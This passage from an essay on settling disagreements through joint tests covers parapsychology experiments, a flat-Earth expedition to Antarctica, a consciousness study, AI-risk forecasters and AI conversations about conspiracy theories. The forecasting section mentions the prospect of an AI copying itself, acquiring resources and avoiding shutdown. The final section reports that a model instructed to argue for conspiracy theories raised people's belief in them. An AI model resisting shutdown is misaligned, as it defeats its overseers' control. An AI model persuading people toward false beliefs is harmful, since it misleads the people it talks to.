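Schurz replies that he rejects the reports because they are poor evidence, not because they describe miracles. He asks for several independent sources and for observations described in terms that anyone can learn by looking. If the event can be reproduced, he also expects other people to have reproduced it. The demand for independence is reasonable, since reports copied from the same source count as only one. Schurz thinks most miracle stories lack independent sources because each writer reworked an earlier story.

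He adds that thousands of religions report miracles in support of incompatible doctrines, so such reports can't be generally reliable. Hume made a similar argument. Pitts answers that a miracle need not prove everything that the people who report it believe. Some Christians have accepted that pagan oracles made true predictions but attributed them to demons.

He also complains that Schurz's standards would exclude any one-off miracle in the distant past, even if it happened, because it can't be repeated on request. Someone who finds the evidence too weak could suspend judgment instead of concluding that no miracle took place. This is a fair criticism of anyone who treats a missing record as proof of failure. But it doesn't help the believer much, because a method needs actual successes to gain weight, and a report about which everyone has suspended judgment doesn't count as one.

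A believer who counts the Bible's fulfilled prophecies as successes and a critic who thinks they were written after the events will give scripture different scores. Both can then apply Schurz's formula correctly and favour different methods. Pitts concludes that people still have to judge which reports are plausible, and that these judgments work much like priors.

### Too few predictions, or none

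Even with an agreed record, the theorem is of little use when two methods rarely differ. John Clendinnen, who also worked on Reichenbach's argument, imagined a clairvoyant who accepts scientific predictions except on two or three occasions, and is right each time. Suppose there are three such occasions in 1,000 rounds, and the scientist is completely wrong on each. At the standard setting, the clairvoyant ends up with 56 percent of the weight and the scientist with 44. If the clairvoyant had been wrong all three times, the weights would be reversed. The guarantee allows the meta-inductivist to fall up to 19 points behind the better method, but the two methods' scores differ by only three. Scoring only the three disputed events doesn't help much, because over so few rounds the guarantee still allows a loss of 0.34 points a round.

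A prediction also has to be clear enough to score. When Croesus asked the oracle at Delphi whether he should attack Persia, it told him that he would destroy a great empire if he did. He attacked and lost his own empire. The oracle's admirers could have counted the prediction as a success whoever won.

Some rival claims make the same predictions, so a track record can't decide between them. In 1857 the naturalist Philip Gosse proposed that God had created the fossils directly. Pitts observes that someone who takes this view can claim every success of modern science along with every success in scripture. No future measurement will favour the geologist over Gosse, or over a creationist who thinks God made the rocks with their present lead ratios. Other claims, such as "God forgives me", don't lead to a prediction that both sides agree on. And a person who has promised to reject any evidence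 against scripture may agree to test predictions, but will not accept a result that contradicts scripture.

A track record is most useful when two methods make different, definite predictions about many events that both sides can watch. Morton came close to this when he asked his friends in the oil industry how their creationist training had held up. People who can't agree about an old record, such as Herodotus's, can also start a new one. If a believer says that a living prophet can foresee earthquakes, the two sides can write down the prophet's forecasts and a seismologist's and compare both with what happens.

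## What happens when opponents test a factual question together?

A believer and a sceptic who want to score a prophet's earthquake forecasts first have to agree on who will keep the records and how many hits would count as success. When people with opposite expectations design a study together, psychologists call it an adversarial collaboration. The name comes from Daniel Kahneman, who tried the method with several of his critics and came to think that it seldom changes participants' minds.

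Recent cases mostly support his view. Opponents who agree on a method in advance usually accept the numbers it produces, but the side that predicted wrongly tends to find a reason the test was not quite right. That reason usually rests on an assumption about the details of the experiment, and only occasionally on a first principle.

### The sense of being stared at

Most people say they have at some time felt somebody staring at them and turned round to find they were right. In the early 1990s Richard Wiseman, a British psychologist and sceptic, and Marilyn Schlitz, an American parapsychologist, each tested whether people can sense an unseen gaze. Schlitz found evidence that they can, and Wiseman found none. In 1995 they ran the experiment together at his university to find out why their results differed.

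Each volunteer sat alone with electrodes on two fingers, which measured changes in the skin's electrical resistance, a sign of arousal. A camera sent the volunteer's picture to a room about 20 metres away, where either Wiseman or Schlitz concentrated on the volunteer for 16 half-minute periods and turned their attention elsewhere for another 16. They followed a list that mixed the two kinds of period in an unpredictable order. Both experimenters used the same rooms, equipment and pool of volunteers, and each tested 16 people.

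Wiseman and Schlitz reported in *Experimenter Effects and the Remote Detection of Staring* that they had again got different results. Schlitz's volunteers were more aroused when she was staring at them, with a p-value of .04, meaning chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about 4 percent of the time. Wiseman's volunteers showed no sign of an effect, with a p-value of .64. When they repeated the study at Schlitz's laboratory in California with 35 volunteers each, the p-values were .05 for her and .69 for him.

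The evidence that something about the experimenter made the difference is weaker than it seems. One result can pass the usual threshold of .05 and another fail it without the two being reliably different from each other. When Wiseman and Schlitz compared their volunteers directly in the first study, the p-value was .17. A rough calculation from the effect sizes in the second study gives about .28. Most volunteers in the first study also went to whichever experimenter was free, so they weren't properly randomized.

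Schlitz and Wiseman had certainly behaved differently. In interviews reported in the German-language paper *Stillschweigendes Wissen in der Remote Staring-Forschung* (Watt, Wiseman and Schlitz, 2005), Schlitz said that she used to pray or collect herself before a session. She told volunteers that the experiment had worked before and tried to find out what would provoke them, such as a fear of snakes, so that she could use it while staring. Wiseman explained the task politely and left, and he found the staring extremely boring.

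They designed a third study to find out whether Schlitz's warm welcome or her staring had produced her earlier results. One experimenter greeted the volunteer and attached the electrodes, and then either the same experimenter or the other one did the staring. This gave four combinations, with about 25 volunteers in each. If the welcome mattered, the volunteers Schlitz greeted should have responded no matter who stared at them, and if her staring mattered, those she stared at should have responded no matter who had greeted them.

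Neither the greeter nor the starer had a statistically significant effect. The Parapsychological Association's *Proceedings of Presented Papers* (2005) gives p-values of .50 for the greeter and .64 for the starer. Even when Schlitz did both jobs, as in the earlier studies, the p-value was .87. This time, the volunteers sat in a steel-walled chamber and the equipment was better.

Schlitz, Wiseman and colleagues (2006), in *Of two minds*, offered two explanations for why the effect found in the first two studies disappeared in the third. The first two studies might have been flukes or contained an undetected flaw, or the effect might be real and something in the third study, such as the experimenters' loss of enthusiasm, had disrupted it. In the conference version, they predicted that sceptics would prefer the first explanation and proponents the second, and said that the results did not allow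 a firm choice. They had agreed on the procedure beforehand, but not on what either side would conclude if the effect disappeared, and the paper records no change of mind by either.

Schlitz held something close to a first principle. She told Watt that an experimenter can't truly intend to affect someone without some belief that it is possible, and that treating this research as standard science is part of the problem. If she is right, a sceptic's failure to find the effect is no evidence against it. But she also accepted random ordering and blind testing, and admitted that her rituals might be superstition. She did half of the staring in the third study herself, so her principle doesn't explain why that study found no effect, unless her own belief had weakened.

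### An experiment that both camps approved

The Transparent Psi Project went further and settled beforehand what each result would mean. It tested a claim by Daryl Bem, an American social psychologist, who reported in 2011 that people can sense future events. Bem's participants saw two curtains on a computer screen and guessed which one hid a picture. The computer chose the position at random only after they had guessed. When the picture was erotic, they guessed correctly in 53.1 percent of 1,560 trials, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance.

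Kekecs, Palfi and colleagues (2023), in *Raising the value of research studies in psychological science*, invited researchers who had taken part in the debate to help design a repeat of this experiment. The panel had 29 members, including Bem. Fifteen accepted his interpretation and fourteen rejected it. Twenty-five members, 12 proponents and 13 sceptics, rated the quality of the plan and suggested improvements, then received a revised version with everyone's anonymous comments. After this second round, the panel agreed that the plan was of high quality and secure against the usual causes of false positives.

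The plan fixed the numbers of trials at which the researchers could analyse the data and stop. They would declare a winner only if four different statistical tests all favoured the same side. They also wrote a conclusion for every possible outcome, and the panel approved these in advance. During the experiment, every guess went straight to a public website that kept a permanent record of changes, and outside auditors checked the software and the data.

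Ten laboratories in nine countries tested 2,115 people. In 37,836 trials with erotic pictures, they guessed correctly 49.89 percent of the time. At Bem's rate they would have made about 1,160 more correct guesses than chance predicts, but they made about 40 fewer. All four statistical tests favoured chance at the first point at which the study could stop.

Kekecs and colleagues calculate that this result is 72 times as likely if people guess at random as if they do better than chance, though the figure depends on how large an effect one expects. By Bayes' rule, a proponent who accepted that figure and had started with odds of 99 to 1 in favour of Bem's effect should have ended with odds of about 1.4 to 1.

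The agreed conclusion was that this experiment is unlikely to produce evidence for extrasensory perception (ESP), but that ESP might still be very rare, extremely weak or dependent on some unknown condition. A proponent could therefore approve the design, accept the result and go on believing in ESP without breaking any promise. Some of the conclusion's caution is fair, because the study could easily have missed a true success rate of 50.2 percent. But the panel also managed to agree by testing a much narrower claim than the one that divided them.

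The panel's sceptics accepted the result. One of them, French, concludes in *The Transparent Psi Project* that it shows "as conclusively as humanly possible" that Bem's original effect was not real. Kekecs and colleagues planned to survey the panel later about the value of the process. Their paper does not report how many proponents changed their minds.

The Psi Encyclopedia's *Transparent Psi Project* includes objections from two parapsychologists. One of them, Patrizio Tressoldi, had led one of the ten laboratories and tested 291 people there. He argued afterwards that researchers should use specially selected people in states of consciousness that favour ESP. His argument relies on an auxiliary assumption, one that connects a theory to a particular test, and researchers can check it by repeating the experiment with such people. But it does little to defend Bem's result, because Bem had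 also used ordinary students in an ordinary state of mind.

Dean Radin, who had worked with Wiseman and Schlitz on their third study, made a more fundamental objection. He thinks strict advance registration and recording rest on the assumptions that observing a system does not affect it and that exact repetition shows whether an effect is real. In his view, these assumptions suit many physical systems but work poorly for subtle mental effects. This dispute does involve an epistemic principle. Someone who thinks repeatable experiments are a poor guide to ESP has little reason to stop believing in it when an experiment fails to repeat, but also can't count successful repetitions as strong evidence for it.

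A sceptic can also doubt the value of a joint test. In *Why I'm not participating in the Transparent Psi Project*, Gelman (2017) explains that he turned down an invitation to the panel because he thought registering a plan in advance would not solve the problem of small effects and poor measurements. He also worried that a positive result might occur by chance and add to the confusion.

*Metascientific replication project with the advanced meta-experimental protocol* (Walleczek, von Stillfried and colleagues, 2025) reports three online runs of the experiment, with 26,483 people in all. Bem's effect did not appear in any of them. In the first study, people did slightly worse than chance, with 49.48 percent correct. In a second study, planned to check this, they were correct in 49.65 percent of 127,000 trials, with a p-value of .013. In the third, they were correct in 50.07 percent of 217,800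 trials, so the below-chance result did not recur.

Walleczek and colleagues think a statistical accident or a flaw in the method is the more plausible explanation. They note that someone with a different view of the mind might say that participants had sensed the erotic pictures in advance and avoided them, or that the experimenters' psychic powers had interfered. Interference by experimenters could excuse almost any failure. Kekecs and colleagues had tested one version of this idea and found that participants did no better when the experimenter in the room believed in the paranormal.

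### The midnight sun in Antarctica

The shape of the Earth is simpler to test. On the usual flat-Earth map, the North Pole is at the centre of a disc, Antarctica is a wall of ice around the rim, and the Sun circles overhead. The Sun could stay in view for 24 hours near the centre, so the map can account for the Arctic's midnight sun. But someone in Antarctica would have to lose sight of the Sun as it moved towards the far side of the disc.

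The globe model instead predicts that in mid-December the Sun should circle Union Glacier, a camp in Antarctica, all day without setting. The camp is at 79.8 degrees south, and the Sun is then overhead at about 23.3 degrees south, so its lowest point in the sky at the camp should be 79.8 + 23.3 − 90, or about 13 degrees above the horizon.

Kloptdatwel's *Het beslissende experiment* (2024) names five prominent flat-Earth advocates who had agreed that a 24-hour sun in Antarctica is impossible on a flat Earth. They included Eric Dubay, David Weiss and Jeran Campanella, who runs the YouTube channel Jeranism. Will Duffy, a pastor from Colorado, decided to take people from both sides to Antarctica to look for the 24-hour sun. He called the trip the Final Experiment and, according to PR Newswire's *Pastor Taking Flat Earthers to Antarctica to End the Debate*, meant it to end the debate "once and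 for all".

Duffy promised to concede that the Earth was flat if the Sun was not visible for 24 hours, according to IFLScience's *What Happened During Flat Earthers' Final Experiment in Antarctica*. The flat-Earthers' commitments varied. Baptist News Global quotes Lisbeth Acosta, who went, as saying she would "have to reconsider" a 24-hour sun because the current flat-Earth model did not account for it. Weiss and Dubay were offered a free trip but did not go.

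In December 2024 Duffy, four flat-Earthers and four people who accept the globe flew to Union Glacier. The Sun did not set. They livestreamed it for three days, according to *The Final Experiment (expedition)* on Kris Yotam's wiki.

Campanella had been pretty sure that there was no 24-hour sun. "All right, guys, sometimes, you are wrong in life," he said in a video that ScienceAlert quotes. At first he accepted the observation without saying what shape the Earth was. Nightingale reports in *'Flat-Earth' YouTuber admits 'midnight sun' exists after visit to Antarctica* that Campanella told viewers they would have to find out for themselves what it meant. But he acknowledged that his own flat-Earth model no longer worked. Austin Whitsitt, another traveller, also accepted that the Sun had stayed up, but called it a single data point that neither refuted a flat Earth nor proved a globe.

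Whitsitt is right that one observation can't rule out every flat map, since somebody could put the South Pole at the centre instead of the North Pole. But then the Arctic would be at the rim and have no midnight sun, and flat-Earthers already accept that it has one. To keep a flat Earth, they would need a new account of how the Sun moves or how its light travels, and that account would also have to give the right times of sunrise and sunset everywhere else.

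The wider movement was less impressed. ChurchLeaders' *Pastor Takes Flat-Earthers to Antarctica* reports at least one convert, but also that others remained doubtful and some treated Duffy as a villain. Some flat-Earthers who had stayed at home said the travellers had faked the footage. Such suspicions could draw on an existing theory, described in ExplorersWeb's *Flat Earthers Puzzled by Observable Evidence That the Earth Is Not Flat*, that powerful people keep flat-Earthers out of Antarctica to hide the truth.

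The people who saw the Sun for themselves accepted that it stayed up, while those who rejected the observation had only seen it on a screen. Flat-Earthers generally say that people should trust their own eyes over what scientists tell them, and the trip let the travellers do that, so this isn't much of a clash of first principles. Viewers at home had to trust the travellers, and those who suspected a conspiracy could treat a convincing film as a sign that the conspiracy was well organised, as B did with reports from an instrument that might be wired backwards.

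### Two theories of consciousness

First principles are more explicit in a dispute between neuroscientists about consciousness. Giulio Tononi's *integrated information theory* starts from axioms that he takes to be evident to anyone who is conscious, such as that every experience is unified and has a specific content. From these he concludes that a physical system can be conscious only if its parts affect one another in a way that makes the whole more than a collection of separate pieces.

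The rival *global neuronal workspace theory*, which Stanislas Dehaene helped develop, starts from experiments comparing brain activity when people notice something and when they don't. According to the theory, people become conscious of information when a network that includes the front of the brain makes it available to many other systems, such as memory and speech.

Supporters of both theories worked with researchers committed to neither, and registered their predictions before collecting the data. The Cogitate Consortium (2025) published the results in *Nature* as *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*. In the study, 256 people looked at faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds each. The researchers recorded the participants' brain activity by three methods, including electrodes already implanted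 in some patients to treat epilepsy.

| Question | Integrated information | Global workspace | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where does the brain represent what a person sees? | At the back; adding the front should not help | At the front as well | The front carried some information, such as whether the picture was a face, but not all that people saw |
| How long does the activity last? | As long as the picture is visible | A burst when the picture appears and another when it disappears | Some activity at the back lasted; the second burst at the front was mostly missing |
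| Which areas synchronise? | Areas at the back, for as long as the picture lasts | The front and the back, briefly | No lasting synchrony at the back; some between front and back |

Neither theory predicted everything correctly. Integrated information theory did better on the duration of activity, and the workspace theory did better on synchrony. Because both sides had committed to their predictions beforehand, everyone could see which ones had failed.

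Neither side gave up its theory, and they still disagreed about how much the failures mattered. Tononi's side stressed its successes and suggested that the electrodes had covered too little of the brain to pick up the missing synchrony. Dehaene's side suggested that viewers might not have been conscious of the moment when a picture disappeared, since they did not need to notice it for their task. Both explanations are auxiliary assumptions that further experiments can test, for instance by asking people to report when the picture disappears.

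The test hardly put the axioms themselves at risk. Getting from "every experience is unified" to "activity at the back of the brain will last as long as the picture" requires assuming that the back of the brain has the right kind of wiring. If the prediction fails, a supporter can give up that assumption and keep the axiom.

Other scientists made a similar complaint in September 2023, a few months after the first results became public, when 124 researchers signed an open letter calling integrated information theory pseudoscience. They argued that the experiments had not tested the theory's central claims, some of which imply that quite simple inactive circuits could be conscious. Many other researchers, including some critics of the theory, thought the label was unfair. The carefully agreed experiment had made the disagreement about brain activity more precise, but the argument over whether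 the theory was scientific became more heated.

### Forecasters who disagreed about the risk from AI

Some disagreements concern events that nobody can observe yet. In 2023 the US-based Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about whether artificial intelligence would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. It defined this roughly as human extinction or a collapse to a very small population. Eleven were worried experts and eleven were sceptics, most of whom were "superforecasters" with a record of unusually accurate predictions.

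The two groups spent weeks reading, discussing and writing down each other's arguments. According to the institute's report, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), the worried group's median probability of catastrophe fell from 25 to 20 percent, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent. The worried group's median odds of catastrophe were still about 200 times the sceptics'.

The institute examined several explanations:

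- **Misunderstanding or lack of effort.** This did not explain much, because the participants engaged with the arguments and could describe the other side's position well.
- **Different expectations for the next few years.** These explained little of the gap, since the two groups' forecasts for 2030 were often fairly close.
- **Different expectations for the longer term.** These explained much more. The groups disagreed about how soon AI would greatly exceed human abilities, how hard it would be to control, and how well society would respond.
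- **Different views of the world in general.** There was some evidence for this too. The sceptics gave more weight to how slowly the world usually changes and wanted strong evidence for an unprecedented disaster. The worried group gave more weight to arguments about what a new kind of technology might do.

The participants also looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and might bring their views closer together. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, or a similar group would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The participants estimated how each possible answer would change their views. On average, by these estimates, learning the answer would close only about 1 percentage point of the 20-point gap.

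These questions run to 2030, so nobody can yet count one as a "no". But the institute has scored some short-term forecasts from a 2022 tournament on threats to humanity. Superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 percent chance of reaching the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave it 8.6 percent. AI systems reached it in July 2025. Both groups had underestimated progress, the superforecasters more so. Across all the questions, however, people who were more worried about the long-term risk were not clearly more accurate than those who were less worried, so these early results did not show whose forecasts for 2100 to trust.

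The two groups were much closer on a broader question. The sceptics gave a median probability of 30 percent, and the worried group 40 percent, to severe harm from AI over the next thousand years. Severe harm included very low human well-being as well as extinction or a large fall in population. Much of the disagreement was therefore about timing and the kind of harm. The rest was about how far to trust past patterns when something new comes along. That is close to a first principle, but the participants treated it as a matter of degree, and none needed to reject the other side's evidence altogether.

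### Conversations about conspiracy theories

In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) tested the common claim that evidence can't change the minds of people who believe in conspiracy theories. They asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that convinced them. GPT-4 Turbo, an AI model from OpenAI, then tried to change their minds in a three-round conversation, responding to the evidence each person had given. People in a comparison group talked to the model about something unrelated.

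The conversations reduced belief by about 20 percent on average, so someone who started with a confidence of 80 out of 100 would typically end up at about 64. The reduction was still there two months later. In the first of the two main experiments, about a quarter of the believers dropped below the midpoint of the scale. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the model's claims and rated 127 true and one misleading. The model did not reduce belief in conspiracies that had really happened.

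The AI was instructed to persuade the participants, who had not agreed on a method or promised to accept a result, so this was not an adversarial collaboration. The study does show that many of them were responding to evidence all along. Suppose a person believes that the US government planned the attacks of 11 September 2001, and their reason is that jet fuel can't melt steel. That reason depends on a claim about steel. Learning that steel loses much of its strength well below its melting point takes the reason away, and the believer can see this without adopting a new first principle.

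Later experiments support that explanation. In *Just the facts*, Costello and colleagues (2025) varied the model's instructions and found that the conversations lost most of their effect when the model could not use facts and evidence. In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs even when the AI is perceived as human*, Boissin and colleagues (2025) told some of their 955 participants that they were talking to a human expert. The effect was about the same, so people were not just deferring to a machine they thought impartial.

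But a persuasive conversation can also lead people away from the truth. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), Costello and colleagues used GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, with 2,724 people who were unsure about a conspiracy theory. When the researchers told the model to argue for the theory, it raised belief about as much as it lowered belief when arguing against it. A further conversation could reverse this increase, and telling the model to use only accurate information made it much less effective at promoting conspiracy theories.

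Feldman distinguishes a warranted resolution from people simply giving in. By that distinction, the fall in belief in the 2024 study is good news only because nearly all of the model's claims were true. Most participants also kept much of their original belief, and the people who most distrust AI or researchers may never have signed up.

### What people fall back on

When the participants had agreed on a method beforehand, they generally accepted the data it produced. Tressoldi and Radin did not dispute the count of correct guesses, but they objected to the kind of experiment. The flat-Earthers who went to Antarctica agreed that the Sun had stayed above the horizon. In the consciousness study, both sides could see which predictions had failed.

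Agreement on the larger question was much rarer, and the clearest change of mind came from Campanella. The flat-Earth map he had defended predicted almost directly what he should see, and he could make the observation himself. Morton, the creationist who changed his mind while working with seismic data, was in a similar position. It is much harder to derive such direct predictions from ESP or theories of consciousness, because nobody knows exactly what conditions ESP would need or how an axiom about experience should show up on a brain scan.

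The remaining disagreement rested mostly on auxiliary assumptions. Some of these may be reasonable, since experiments do fail for mundane reasons and electrodes can miss things. A fair test is whether a new assumption makes a prediction that people can check. Tressoldi's does, because researchers can select gifted participants and test them under equally strict conditions. If that experiment also failed and he added another condition, the assumption would start to look like a way of protecting ESP from any result.

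Doubts about the experimenters were most prominent among people who had not taken part. This is a good argument for letting opponents handle the equipment, or at least choose who does. But members of a movement can still disown their representatives for reporting a result they reject. After the trip, some flat-Earthers who had already distrusted scientists also distrusted Campanella.

Radin's objection is the clearest case of a first principle blocking agreement, and Schlitz's view that an experimenter has to believe may be another. Different general views about how the world changes explained part of the gap between the AI forecasters. The experiment did not refute Tononi's axioms, mainly because it did not test them. In the other disputes, people mostly shared the relevant standards and disagreed about whom to trust or what a theory implied.

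These cases probably make joint testing look more promising than it is for the deepest disagreements. People who agree to a test have already accepted that its result could count against them. A creationist who holds to the Answers Academy statement has not accepted this, and would have to set the statement aside before he and a geologist could design an experiment about the age of the Earth.
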